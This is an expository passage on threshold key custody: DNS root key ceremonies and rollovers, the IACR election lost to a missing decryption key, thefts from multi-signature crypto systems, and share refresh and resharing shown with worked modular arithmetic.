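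Signing further ahead reduced the number of ceremonies during the pandemic but had a different drawback. If a thief stole one of Verisign's keys, the signatures already made for later months would still authenticate it. IANA's policy normally forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. It allows an exception if executives of both organisations approve, but IANA must then withhold the later signatures from Verisign until they come within the usual limit. IANA added an extended-signing scenario to its disaster procedure on 7 April 2020, so it had written down at least this exception before the ceremony.

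If both sites are out of reach, IANA staff can, as a last resort, create a temporary root key in another module and publish it as a new trust anchor. Recovery would then depend on many people outside ICANN, because the key would work only where the operators of checking software accepted it as genuine.

### The election that nobody could count

In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not decrypt the result of its election. Its members had voted online for a month to fill seven positions, using Helios, a system that encrypts ballots. Decrypting the result required private keys from all three trustees, and one of them, the cryptographer Moti Yung, had lost his.

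The IACR called the loss of the key "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said it was technically impossible to obtain the result. It annulled the election and immediately started another. heise online's *WTF* reported that Yung resigned as a trustee and that the association would introduce a written procedure for handling keys. The IACR also lowered the threshold to two of three.

The IACR had required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude to learn the result or read individual votes. The new rule makes such collusion possible. Readers noticed this in the comments on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog post *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), which gives the announcement, and one proposed three of five instead. With the usual illustrative 5% chances of corruption and of absence, which here includes losing a key, the options compare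 as follows.

| Arrangement | Capture | Lockout | Can two trustees collude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 (old rule) | 0.01% | 14.3% | No |
| 2-of-3 (new rule) | 0.73% | 0.73% | Yes |
| 3-of-4 | 0.05% | 1.4% | No |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | No |

The change makes lockout about twenty times less likely and capture nearly sixty times more likely. Adding a fourth trustee would have let the election survive one lost key while keeping the original promise that no two trustees could read the votes. A fifth would have allowed for two.

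The new rule is still easy to defend if trustees are much more likely to be careless than corrupt, which seems a fair guess for prominent members of a scholarly society. If each has a 2% chance of losing a key and a 0.1% chance of being willing to collude, lost keys would cause a lockout in about 5.9% of elections under the old rule and 0.12% under the new one. The chance of two corrupt trustees would be only about three in a million.

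A lockout is also easier to recover from than a leak. The IACR repeated its election after the lockout, but it could not have made leaked votes secret again. An association that cared more about secrecy than about avoiding delay could reasonably accept a high risk of lockout if it did so knowingly.

ICANN recovered from its stuck safe because a locksmith could drill it, though dishonest staff could exploit the same weakness. The IACR's encryption had no such bypass, so without the lost election key, officials with a legitimate reason to open the ballots were as unable to do so as an attacker.

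ICANN does use secret sharing for the key that protects the root key's backups. That key is split into seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it, held by another group of outside representatives in places such as bank deposit boxes. Each representative must prove once a year that they still have their share, so IANA has a chance to replace a lost one before the shares are needed. An election could similarly require every trustee to demonstrate a working key before voting opens, and keep a spare trustee in case a key is lost after that.

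## Thefts from systems that required several signatures

Thieves attack digital money constantly, whereas there is no public record of anyone trying to steal the DNS root key. A valid signature can move the money in seconds, and no bank can reverse the payment. The transfers appear on blockchains, which are public ledgers maintained by many computers, so outsiders can measure a theft and sometimes watch it happen. Digital finance has therefore produced the largest public record of threshold custody under determined attack.

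Some of the systems in the table split one key into shares and use threshold signatures. Others give each keyholder a separate key and release money once enough of them have signed.

| Date | System | Threshold | Loss | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Ronin | 5-of-9 | About $620 million | The keyholders were independent |
| February 2025 | Bybit | 3 signatures | About $1.5 billion | The signers could see what they were approving |
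| 1 April 2026 | Drift | 2-of-5, recently 3-of-5 | About $280 million | The signers understood what they approved and when it could take effect |
| 18 April 2026 | KelpDAO | 1-of-1, earlier 2-of-2 | About $292 million | The verifier's data were true |
| 15 May 2026 | THORChain | About two-thirds, such as 12-of-18 | About $10.7 million | No participant could sign alone |
| 29 October 2026 | Binance | Not public | About $6.34 billion, nearly half of it frozen | Only proper requests reached the signing system |
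| 21 November 2026 | Chainflip | 100-of-150 | About $12.6 million | The keyholders' computers would not fail together (suspected) |

The attackers often worked for a state. The FBI (2025) blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft, and it has also blamed North Korea for the Ronin and Binance thefts. North Korea denies such accusations.

### One company with five keys

Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity. Its bridge, a service that holds money on one blockchain and issues matching tokens on another, required signatures from five of its nine keyholders. Sky Mavis, the game's developer, held four of the nine keys. A fifth belonged to an organisation of the game's players and investors, which had let Sky Mavis sign for it during a busy period in late 2021. The arrangement ended that December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so an intruder in Sky Mavis's systems could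 produce all five signatures.

The earlier 0.003% capture risk for a 5-of-9 arrangement assumes nine independent keyholders, each with a 5% chance of corruption. If one company controls five of the signatures, the risk is at least that company's own 5%, about 1,500 times higher. Nobody noticed the Ronin bridge theft for six days, until a customer could not make a withdrawal. Most of the money was never recovered, according to Cointelegraph's *Binance recovers $5.8M in funds connected to Ronin bridge exploit*.

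The mistake recurred in June 2026, when malware on a single developer's machine reached seven keys belonging to Humanity Protocol, a digital identity project, according to The Defiant. Anyone judging such a system needs to know who holds each key and on which machine.

### Honest signers, false requests

In February 2025, signers at the exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer out of a cold wallet, one whose keys stay offline, but the instruction they signed gave thieves control of the wallet. Gerut (2026), citing the FBI, traces the theft to the laptop of a software developer at the outside platform the signers used to view and prepare transactions. The attackers could therefore show every signer the same false information.

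No Bybit signer was corrupt and nobody stole a signer's key. The signers all relied on the same false page, a kind of capture that the binomial formula leaves out. Raising the threshold would have helped little, since a fourth or fifth signer would have seen the same page.

The attack on Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, took longer to prepare. Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* describes a six-month operation in which the attackers invented identities and met Drift's contributors in person in several countries. They wanted the powers of Drift's Security Council, five keyholders who could change how the platform worked. In a statement quoted by Garcia (2026), Drift described a "rapid takeover" of those powers.

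A signed instruction on Solana normally expires within a minute or two, but an optional feature keeps it valid indefinitely. The attackers used this feature to collect approvals in advance and, according to the security firm BlockSec, held them until they chose to act. Nexus Mutual writes that the attackers obtained signatures months ahead, while the research firm Four Pillars dates the preparations on the blockchain from 23 March. Drift replaced its signing group on 27 March, so any approvals from the new group were at most five days old when the attackers used them.

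Drift had also lowered its threshold from 3-of-5 to 2-of-5 only days before the theft. If each signer independently has the usual 5% chance of being compromised, this change makes capture about twenty times as likely. According to Blockaid, the attackers had their second approval by 30 March. Under the old rule, they would still have had to deceive a third signer without raising suspicion, though they might have succeeded.

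KelpDAO, which issues tokens backed by ether, had made a similar change. Its bridge released tokens when automated verifiers confirmed a matching transaction on another blockchain. LayerZero, the company that ran the remaining verifier, reported that an attacker tricked one of its developers in March and then tampered with the internal servers that supplied the verifier's data (LayerZero, 2026). The verifier followed its normal procedure using false information, much as Bybit's signers had.

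KelpDAO had earlier reduced the number of verifiers from two to one, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero's Incident Report Says Kelp Downgraded From 2-of-2 to 1-of-1 DVN*. KelpDAO replies that LayerZero approved the setting. LayerZero's new default is 3-of-3, the same rule that locked the IACR out of its own election. The rule is easier to defend here because a well-run server should be unavailable far less than 5% of the time and operators can repair it. The extra verifiers add protection only if they get their data from different sources.

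### One validator signs alone

THORChain lets people exchange coins between blockchains. More than a hundred operators, called validators, run it, and groups of them guard its vaults with threshold signatures. Two-thirds of a group must sign, for example 12 of 18. On 15 May 2026, a validator that had joined two days earlier emptied one of the five vaults.

THORChain found that the validator had combined three flaws in THORChain's software for GG20, an older threshold signature scheme. Together, the flaws let the validator sign for the whole vault without recruiting eleven others. Each flaw looked minor by itself, and all three had been there since THORChain's early use of the scheme.

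If each of 18 validators independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least 12 are corrupt is about three in a trillion. If a flaw lets any member sign alone, one corrupt validator is enough, and the chance of at least one is 60%. Adding members to a group with this flaw makes it less safe. THORChain was also open to any operator who put up enough money, so the attacker could apply to become a keyholder.

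Coins that used a different signature scheme were not exposed, which is some evidence for mixing designs. As Peterson (2026) pointed out in *One bad node*, other projects were running the same cryptography as THORChain. A single flaw could therefore threaten organisations that had nothing else in common. In *Announcing mpcsec.org*, the security firm zkSecurity introduces a public register of such flaws, which it compiled with others.

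Faulty code can also cause lockout. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) disclosed that one malicious participant could secretly raise the threshold in several implementations of distributed key generation. The group's polynomial is the sum of everyone's polynomials. If four members of a 3-of-5 group contribute parabolas and the fifth contributes a cubic, the sum is a cubic, so three shares no longer determine it. Honest members can prevent this by checking that everyone has published the right number of public values.

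### Binance and Chainflip: causes still under investigation

The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, was probably the largest ever from a crypto business. It hit the exchange's hot wallets, which stay online to pay customers. According to Binance's first incident report, quoted in Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), the attackers began in June by learning the names and roles of the wallet engineers through a tampered programming tool. In September a fake recruiter persuaded another engineer to run malicious code on a work computer. The attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two more engineers, and eventually gained access to the service that signs Binance's transactions.

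The Block's *Inside the largest crypto hack on record* (2026) reports that Binance had not identified any leak of a private key. Joshua Chu, a lawyer quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Binance $6.3bn hack explained* (2026), suggested that the attackers may have hijacked "the system that tells the vault to release money". Published accounts do not give a threshold for the hot wallets. If the signing service signed whatever an authorized program requested, splitting its key into shares would not have prevented the theft, however many shares there were. Binance calls its findings preliminary and has promised an independent review.

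Early reports understated the theft from Chainflip, another service for exchanging cryptocurrency between blockchains. The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026) reported on the day of the theft that the Bitcoin vault appeared unaffected. Two days later, Chainflip's incident report put the loss at about $12.6 million, including more than 133 bitcoin, according to Coinzeitung's *Chainflip-Hack traf auch Bitcoin-Tresor*.

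Chainflip suspects that a flaw in third-party networking software let the attacker run code on validators' machines and read their key shares. The attacker had registered as a validator but never joined the active group; registration alone was enough to connect to its members. Chainflip has not confirmed every step.

A safety estimate that treats the 150 keyholders as independent is useless when they all run the same software. If each had an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that 100 were corrupt would be about 1 in 10⁹¹. Chainflip also replaced its key every three days, and had last done so about two and a half days before the Ethereum theft. If its explanation is right, the attacker collected at least 100 shares of the new key in that time.

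In another large case, in September, people claiming to be well-meaning hackers withdrew about 4,000 bitcoin, worth some $320 million, from the wallet of the Liquid Federation, a group that jointly guards a bridge. Narula (2026) described the case the next day, when it was too recent to classify, and warned that her account probably contained errors.

### The systems that held

As in nuclear custody, successes leave little trace. In February 2026 the security council of Scroll, a network built on Ethereum, deployed an urgent software repair after a researcher reported a bug. Its notice, *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2026-02-23*, is short and technical, and few people outside the project will have read it. By its own count, Binance detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool*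 (2026). Few people would have heard of that figure without the theft in October.

The table therefore cannot give a failure rate. If 100 comparable systems were operating in 2026, the five thefts listed for that year would mean that 5% failed. With 5,000 systems, the rate would be 0.1%. No one has a reliable count of these systems, and a fair test would also need the rate of theft from similar systems with a single key.

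The same bias affects which kinds of failure appear in the table. None of these thefts is publicly known to have involved enough willing keyholders to meet the threshold. Such collusion may be rare because thresholds deter it, which would leave only the thefts that thresholds do not prevent. Investigators could also have missed a paid insider, especially in the cases still open.

### Readable approvals

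The natural way to keep signers from being deceived is to give them a separate device that shows what a signature will do. Bybit's signers had hardware wallets with their own screens, but the screens showed technical data that few people could interpret. A readable warning that the instruction would change control of the wallet would probably have stopped the theft. At Drift, the warning would also have had to state that the approval would not expire. Blockaid, which sells an automatic co-signing service, argues that such a co-signer could have blocked the Drift transactions. It would work much like the policy-checking party that Adjedj and colleagues proposed.

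A higher threshold helps against deception when signers have separate, readable displays. If each of three signers independently misses a false request half the time (an illustrative rate), all three miss it only one time in eight, and any signer who notices it can warn the others.

A signature must also cover every detail that affects how a transaction is authorized. OpenZeppelin, a security firm, describes an account with two rules. The rule for large payments requires three of five signers and sets a daily cap, while the rule for small payments is looser. Because of a flaw, the data that signers signed did not include the choice of rule, so even a perfect display of that data would not have shown them which rule applied.

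The displays can also have a common-cause failure, because signers who all buy the same device share its flaws. *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that thieves took $116 million in bitcoin from owners of one make of hardware wallet, Coldcard, in the summer of 2026. Better displays would also not have helped at Ronin, THORChain or Chainflip, where the attackers needed no human approval.

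### Time to object

The thieves took over Drift's council powers in seconds and had emptied the platform within 12 minutes. Most of the Binance theft took about 20 minutes. A mandatory one-day delay before an approved change of control took effect would have given Drift's council time to notice and cancel it. The American Minuteman system also uses a delay, which gives other crews at least half an hour to inhibit a single launch vote.

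A delay prevents theft only if somebody is watching and can cancel the payment. On 1 June 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in the module that delayed payments from GnosisPay accounts. According to CertiK's *GnosisPay Incident Analysis*, the attacker queued 41 transactions, waited out the delay and took the money. The Ronin theft went unnoticed for six days, so a one-day delay would probably have postponed it without preventing it.

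Delays also slow legitimate emergency repairs such as Scroll's. A common compromise lets a small group pause a system immediately but delays any change of control. Anyone who captures the power to pause can cause a lockout, but a temporary lockout usually does less harm than a theft.

Approvals should expire as well. At Drift, the attackers could wait for the best moment because the signatures they had collected stayed valid.

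### Limits that keyholders cannot switch off

Automatic limits do not depend on anyone recognizing a deception. After the 2022 theft, Ronin capped withdrawals from its bridge. In August 2024 a faulty update let outsiders withdraw without valid approvals, and the cap limited the loss to about $12 million of the several hundred million dollars in the bridge.

Dividing money among several vaults also limits how much a thief can take. THORChain lost one of its five vaults. It credits the response to both automatic and manual mechanisms, including a solvency checker that compares what a vault holds with what it should hold. Peterson reports that trading and outgoing payments stopped within eight minutes. Chainflip's system produced a warning after the first Bitcoin withdrawal, but the warning did not trigger an automatic response.

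If Binance's hot wallets together could have paid out no more than $100 million an hour (again an illustrative figure), thieves who went unnoticed for three hours would have taken $300 million, less than 5% of the actual loss. But the cap would have worked only if it ran outside the signing system that the attackers reached. Drift's attackers switched off its withdrawal safeguards once they controlled the council's powers. Raising or removing a limit should therefore need a higher threshold and a longer delay than spending within it.

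The limit that worked best for Binance came from the outside companies that issue dollar-linked coins. They can freeze those coins remotely, and they froze nearly half of the stolen assets. In effect, each issuer could veto transfers of its own coins, and the thieves did not control the issuers. But nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether this way, and the Chainflip thieves converted their dollar-linked coins before the issuers could act.

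A payment cap also delays honest customers when many try to withdraw at the same time. But Binance's customers were locked out anyway, because it suspended withdrawals after the theft and did not begin restoring them until 1 November.

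## Renewing shares, hardware and algorithms

Drift's attackers spent six months preparing. Custody meant to last for decades gives an attacker much longer. Over that time, the devices that hold a key will also wear out, and its algorithm may become easy to break. Keyholders therefore have to replace shares, hardware and algorithms while the key remains in use.

### A thief who moves from one keyholder to the next

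In 1991 the cryptographers Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung described an attacker, now called a mobile adversary, who controls only a few machines at a time, much as a computer virus does. When the owners clean one machine, the attacker moves to another and keeps whatever he has copied. Under a 3-of-5 arrangement, he will have enough shares after breaking into a third machine, even if he never controlled more than one at a time.

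Suppose a thief has an independent 5% chance each year of copying each keyholder's share. His chance of ever holding three usable shares depends heavily on how often the keyholders replace their shares.

| Shares replaced | Within 20 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 75% | Almost 100% |
| Every year | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| Every month | 0.02% | 0.09% |

The table applies only if the thief copies a share and then loses access. Replacing shares helps against past thefts of this kind, but a keyholder who takes a bribe and stays corrupt will pass on each new share.

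The keyholders also have to replace shares faster than an attacker can collect them, and Chainflip's three-day key changes may have been too slow.

### Changing the shares and keeping the key

Share refresh replaces every share without changing the key. Amir Herzberg and colleagues, including Yung, published a practical method in 1995 called proactive secret sharing. In the earlier example of Shamir's scheme, the shares were points on f(x) = 11 + 5x + 3x² modulo 17, and the secret was 11. To refresh them, the keyholders add a random polynomial that equals zero at x = 0, such as g(x) = 4x + 2x². The sum, 11 + 9x + 5x², still equals 11 at x = 0, so the secret stays the same while the shares change.

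| Keyholder | Old share | g(x) modulo 17 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| 4 | 11 | 14 | 8 |
| 5 | 9 | 2 | 11 |

With the same weights as before, keyholders 1, 2 and 3 get 3·8 − 3·15 + 1·15 = −6, which is 11 modulo 17. A thief who copied share 1 before the refresh and shares 2 and 3 after it gets 3·2 − 3·15 + 1·15 = −24, which is 10 modulo 17 instead of 11.

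The thief could correct his old share by adding 6 to it if he knew g, so no single person should choose g. Several keyholders each choose a random polynomial that is zero at x = 0 and deal out its values, and every keyholder adds the values she receives to her share. If the three contributions are x + 5x², 9x + 11x² and 11x + 3x², their total modulo 17 is g. Feldman's check prevents a saboteur from changing the secret by using a polynomial that isn't zero at x = 0. Each contributor publishes 8 raised to each of her coefficients, and the value for the constant term must be 8⁰, or 1.

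A thief who controls two keyholders during the refresh can still work out g, because he sees two points on every contribution and knows that each contribution is zero at x = 0, which is enough to fix a parabola. One more share, stolen just before the refresh, would then complete his set. For this reason, Herzberg and colleagues count a keyholder who is corrupt during a refresh as corrupt in the periods both before and after it. They also have the keyholders replace the keys that encrypt their messages, because a thief with an old decryption key could read each update and apply it to a stolen share.

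Refreshing shares carries a risk of lockout. A keyholder who misses a refresh is left with a useless share, and under a 3-of-5 rule the key can no longer be recovered after three such absences if the others have erased their old shares. The 1995 scheme lets the remaining keyholders rebuild a missing share. They add to their own shares the values of a random polynomial that is zero at the absent keyholder's number, then send her the results. She can use these to calculate her own share but not the key.

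Each refresh also means taking shares out of storage, which exposes them for a while. Monthly refreshes are easy for servers but much less practical for seven people with shares in bank deposit boxes in different countries.

### Handing the key to a new group

Keyholders retire, and an institution may want to change how many it has. Resharing moves the key to a new group, with a new threshold if necessary, without anyone having to assemble it.

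Suppose keyholders 1, 2 and 3, whose refreshed shares are 8, 15 and 15, want to hand control to three new people, any two of whom should be able to act. Each old keyholder treats her share as a secret and splits it among the newcomers. Two points determine a line, so the old keyholders use the lines 8 + 4x, 15 + 4x and 15 + 5x. Each newcomer combines the three numbers she receives using the usual weights of 3, −3 and 1.

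| New keyholder | Numbers received | New share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 2, 3 | 36 − 6 + 3 = 33, or 16 |
| 2 | 16, 6, 8 | 48 − 18 + 8 = 38, or 4 |
| 3 | 3, 10, 13 | 9 − 30 + 13 = −8, or 9 |

The new shares lie on the line 11 + 5x, so the secret is still 11. New keyholders 1 and 2 can recover it with the weights 2 and −1, since 2·16 − 4 = 28, which is 11 modulo 17.

Both refresh and resharing depend on the old keyholders erasing their shares. An institution that raises its threshold from three to five gains little if three former keyholders kept copies, because any three shares from the same old set still give the key. Those keyholders may have left years ago, and perhaps nobody still checks their finances or loyalties.

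Suppose each of five keyholders has a 20% chance of leaving a copy behind, perhaps in a forgotten backup. The chance that at least three of them do so is 5.8%. After ten generations of keyholders, the chance that at least one generation has left a usable set of three or more copies is about 45%.

No calculation can prove that someone has deleted an old share, and witnesses who watch a device being destroyed can't rule out an earlier copy. Replacing the key itself from time to time is more reliable, because a complete set of old shares then recovers a key that no longer opens anything. Everyone who relies on the old key then has to learn the new one.

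### Algorithms with an end date

A key should eventually be replaced even if nobody has stolen it. *Rolling the Root Key* (Huston, 2026) explains that breaking a key is infeasible but not impossible, and that long use gives an attacker more time to try.

A large quantum computer would break today's signing keys and Feldman's public values, but not Shamir's shares. If keyholders had encrypted their refresh messages to each other with ordinary public-key encryption, a thief who had recorded those messages could also use the computer to decrypt them and bring an old stolen share up to date.

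On 27 October 2026, NIST finalized its timetable for replacing vulnerable algorithms, which it will deprecate after 2030 and disallow after 2035. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), owners may keep using a deprecated algorithm if they assess and accept the risk, but they may not use a disallowed one for the purpose in question. Regenscheid (2026) lists the signature schemes RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA among the vulnerable standards, and FROST can produce EdDSA signatures.

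A June 2026 executive order set earlier deadlines for the US government's most sensitive civilian systems. These systems must adopt quantum-resistant ways to establish shared keys by the end of 2030 and quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031.

No known quantum computer can break these algorithms, and nobody knows when one will. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that past algorithm changes took 10 to 20 years from standardization to full use. NIST published its first quantum-resistant standards in August 2024, so a change at the same pace would finish between 2034 and 2044. The 2035 date is near the early end of that range.

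Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, called the 2031 deadline "way too late" in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. She pointed to attackers who collect encrypted data now to decrypt later. This is a strong reason to replace encryption quickly, but a weaker one for signatures, because a forger usually gains nothing from a broken signing key once everyone has stopped accepting it.

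### Why a stolen ciphertext stays vulnerable

Re-encrypting a file with a better algorithm does not protect copies that have already been stolen, because they are still encrypted with the old one. Refreshing the key's shares or replacing the key does not change those copies either. If someone steals a file in 2030 that must stay secret until 2060, the encryption it had when it was stolen must hold for those 30 years.

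Old signatures are easier to preserve because an archive can sign the document and its original signature again with a stronger algorithm before the old one fails. Later readers who trust the archive's date can then tell that the original signature existed before anyone could have forged it.

A ciphertext has to be protected before it is stolen. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*, NIST's report permits hybrid encryption, which combines a conventional method with a quantum-resistant one but requires more computing. Approved symmetric encryption, in which both sides already share a secret key, can also remain in use if it offers at least 128 bits of security.

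For a small and very long-lived secret, the owner can instead store the secret itself as Shamir shares. A thief who copies two of five shares has no ciphertext to save and break with a future computer. But each share is as long as the secret, so storing a large archive as five shares takes five times the space.

### Two replacements in sixteen years

The DNS root is a useful test of how easily a key used worldwide can be replaced. Software called a resolver looks up names for users, and many resolvers check the answers against the root's trust anchor. When ICANN's affiliate, IANA, changes the root key, it cannot install the new one on machines it does not control.

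| Root key | Generated | Period of use |
|---|---|---|
| KSK-2010 | June 2010 | July 2010 to October 2018 |
| KSK-2017 | October 2016 | October 2018 to October 2026 |
| KSK-2023 | April 2023 | None |
| KSK-2024 | April 2024 | Since 11 October 2026 |

Many resolvers update their trust anchors automatically. A resolver adds a new key if, for 30 days, it sees the key signed by one it already trusts. The wait gives the key's owners time to notice if someone who has stolen the old key tries to introduce a false successor.

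IANA had planned its first change of the root key for October 2017. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) explains why it was delayed by a year. A new feature let resolvers report which keys they trusted, but only a small group did so, and the reports were hard to interpret. Some listed keys never used for the root, and others switched back and forth, perhaps because several machines shared one address. ICANN and Verisign used the extra year to contact operators and software developers who had neglected to add the new key.

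The plan after 2018 was to replace the key every three years, but the second replacement took eight. The pandemic first disrupted the ceremonies. IANA then generated KSK-2023 in HSMs whose manufacturer was about to end support, so the key would have remained in use after that support ended. IANA abandoned the key, bought HSMs from another manufacturer and generated KSK-2024 in them a year later. No attacker caused the delay, and the old algorithm was still sound.

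### What broke on 11 October 2026

IANA published KSK-2024 in January 2025, 21 months before it took over. About 500 days after publication, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had adopted it. Adoption followed nearly the same curve as before the 2018 key change.

Few outages followed either change. After the first, ICANN knew of only two internet providers with problems that might have been related, according to a statement quoted by APNIC Labs (2018). After the second, ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had finished as planned and it was evaluating reports of some affected systems, according to the Japanese registry JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026).

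The known failures were scattered. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes an administrator whose servers, running older versions of Ubuntu, could no longer look up signed domains, so email piled up. A router owner reported that the device's firmware contained only the old key.

Nobody has published a count of the users affected, so these reports set only a lower limit. Someone whose home router fails may restore the connection by switching off signature checking, losing its protection, and never tell ICANN. Still, a failure at even one large provider would have been hard to miss, and Google's and Cloudflare's public resolvers checked signatures successfully after the change.

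Removing an old key from resolvers has been harder. Wessels and Arends report that about 3.5% of the resolvers that send these signals still have KSK-2010 configured, seven years after IANA revoked it. Anyone who recovered the private half of that key could probably make these resolvers accept forged DNS records, and a quantum computer could calculate it from the public half. Former keyholders who never erased their shares pose a similar problem.

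### The next algorithm and the one after it

Both changes replaced one RSA key with another. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) acknowledges that there is no established way to move the root to a different algorithm. ICANN plans to generate an ECDSA key in 2027, sign the root with both algorithms for about two years, and destroy the last RSA key material in 2030. NIST will deprecate ECDSA after 2030 because a quantum computer could break it, as it could RSA.

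ICANN has reasons to move the root from RSA to ECDSA, even though ECDSA is not quantum-resistant. ICANN's security committee, SSAC (2026), points out that quantum resistance is less urgent for the root's signatures than for the systems already adopting it. The signatures expire within weeks, and the root holds no secret data that an attacker could store now and decrypt later. ECDSA signatures are also shorter than RSA ones, and the change will give ICANN its first practice in replacing the root's signing algorithm.

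Many resolvers try to keep DNS replies within 1,232 bytes. Replies with both RSA and ECDSA signatures would often exceed that, so ICANN will temporarily shorten Verisign's RSA keys from 2,048 to 1,536 bits. Several people objected because this makes the keys considerably weaker. SSAC accepted the reduction because frequent replacement leaves each key exposed to attack for only about 110 days, too short a time to break it with present methods.

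SSAC also questioned the two years of double signing, since automatic updates take only 30 days, and suggested ending the period once enough resolvers were ready. ICANN replied in its *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) that operators who configure keys by hand may need months or years. It also considers resolver signals too unstable to trigger the next step, because apparent use of the old key fell and then rose again after its revocation in 2019.

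A quantum-resistant root would make the size problem much worse. In the smallest version of NIST's ML-DSA standard, a signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA, and a public key takes 1,312. Either one alone is too big for a 1,232-byte reply.

No date has been set for a quantum-resistant root. Verisign favours having two algorithms ready, a compact one for everyday use and a conservative one in case the first fails. It has not chosen the compact algorithm, and in May 2026 NIST advanced nine more signature candidates to a third round of evaluation. Verisign is particularly concerned about the root because root keys are published long before use, so a flaw could emerge too late to prepare a replacement.

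The likely fallback is SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions but has signatures of at least 7,856 bytes. CircleID's *Preparing DNSSEC for the Post-Quantum Era* describes Verisign's way of sharing one large signature among many records. The signer hashes the records in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues up a tree, then signs only the hashes near the top. Each record comes with the hashes needed to link it to a signed hash. For a tree of 1,024 records, that takes at most ten hashes, or 320 bytes if each is 32 bytes long.

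### A verifier that missed the change

An automatic update works only if the resolver is running while the old and new keys overlap. A router that sat in a box from December 2024 to November 2026 would trust only KSK-2017, which no longer signs the root. A running resolver can have the same problem if it loses its stored keys during a software update, as Root.cz's *Výměna kořenového klíče v DNS proběhne 11. října, otestujte své resolvery* warned.

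Such a machine needs another source of trust. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* offers a file of current root keys with a separate signature, which anyone can check using certificates from ICANN. Software vendors also include the keys in their updates. Both methods rely on another trust anchor, either ICANN's certificates or the vendor's signing key, and these also go out of date. The router may also be unable to find the update server, because looking up the server's name requires the service that has failed.

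An administrator who installs the key by hand needs to check that it is genuine by comparing its full hash with a copy from a source she trusts. ICANN's *Preparing for the Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) tells administrators to look for a key with the tag 38696, which is a convenient way to see whether an update worked. But there are only 65,536 possible tags, so a forger could easily make a false key with the same one.

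IANA could also keep a public chain of handovers in which each root key signs the next. A machine switched on after decades offline could follow the chain from the last key it had stored. But anyone who broke one retired key could forge the chain from that point on, and the machine could not distinguish the forgery from the real chain. To prevent this, IANA would have to sign the whole chain again with a stronger algorithm before the old one was broken, and the machine would need some independent way to authenticate the new signature.

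A threshold can help here too. The machine could consult five sources, such as software vendors, libraries and printed records, and accept a key if at least three gave the same one. But if all five had copied the key from IANA's website, a false key there would appear in all of them.

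## Passing keys from one generation of holders to the next

Resharing gives new keyholders working shares, but it does not determine who they should be. Whoever chooses them can reach the threshold by appointing enough allies, without stealing a key or corrupting an existing keyholder. Every appointment may be legal, so outsiders may notice nothing until the appointees act.

### Capture by appointment

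If one outside authority, such as a minister or a company's board, fills every vacancy in a 3-of-5 group, a corrupt authority captures the group at the third vacancy, even if all five original members are honest. When the five serve ten-year terms that end two years apart, the third vacancy comes four years after the first, which gives others some time to notice. That time disappears if all five terms end on the same day. An authority that can also dismiss keyholders can create its own vacancies, as a US president can by firing the secretary of defense.

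The remaining keyholders could choose their new colleagues themselves. No outsider would then control appointments, and the honest members could outvote a single corrupt one. Two corrupt members are more dangerous in a group of five where any three can use the key. If an honest member leaves, the corrupt pair can block any successor by splitting the vote two against two. When a second honest member leaves, the pair can outvote the last one and fill both empty seats with allies. Requiring three votes for every appointment prevents this, but the pair could still block every successor and eventually leave too few holders to use the key.

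Letting holders choose their own successors has two other drawbacks. A corrupt majority can keep choosing its replacements indefinitely, and honest holders tend to pick people they know, who may share their employer or their blind spots.

If five separate bodies fill one seat each, a corrupt body controls only one seat, however often that seat falls vacant. Capture then requires three corrupt bodies. This arrangement raises the risk of lockout, because a body that has dissolved or cannot agree on a holder leaves its seat empty. The bodies must also be separate in practice, which they are not if one government funds them all.

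| Who fills a vacancy | Who is already corrupt | Honest keyholders who must leave before capture |
|---|---|---|
| One outside authority | The authority | 3 |
| One outside authority | The authority and one keyholder | 2 |
| The remaining keyholders, by majority | Two keyholders | 2, with both seats empty at once |
| Five bodies, one seat each | One body | No number is enough |
| Five bodies, one seat each | Three bodies | 3, one from each of their seats |

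Cryptography can add a check on who becomes a keyholder. Resharing a 3-of-5 key takes at least three current keyholders, so they can refuse to issue a share to an appointee they distrust. This helps only if the rules allow them to refuse and a departing keyholder does not hand over her own share.

### How the DNS root replaces its officers

IANA alone appoints the trusted community representatives for the DNS root. According to its *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, volunteers file statements of interest, and IANA picks from them when a seat becomes vacant. It publishes the name and country of everyone it selects but keeps its discussions of candidates confidential, so outsiders cannot tell who was passed over or why. The committee that amends the rules for running the key is also made up of people from ICANN and its affiliate, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS*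 (2024).

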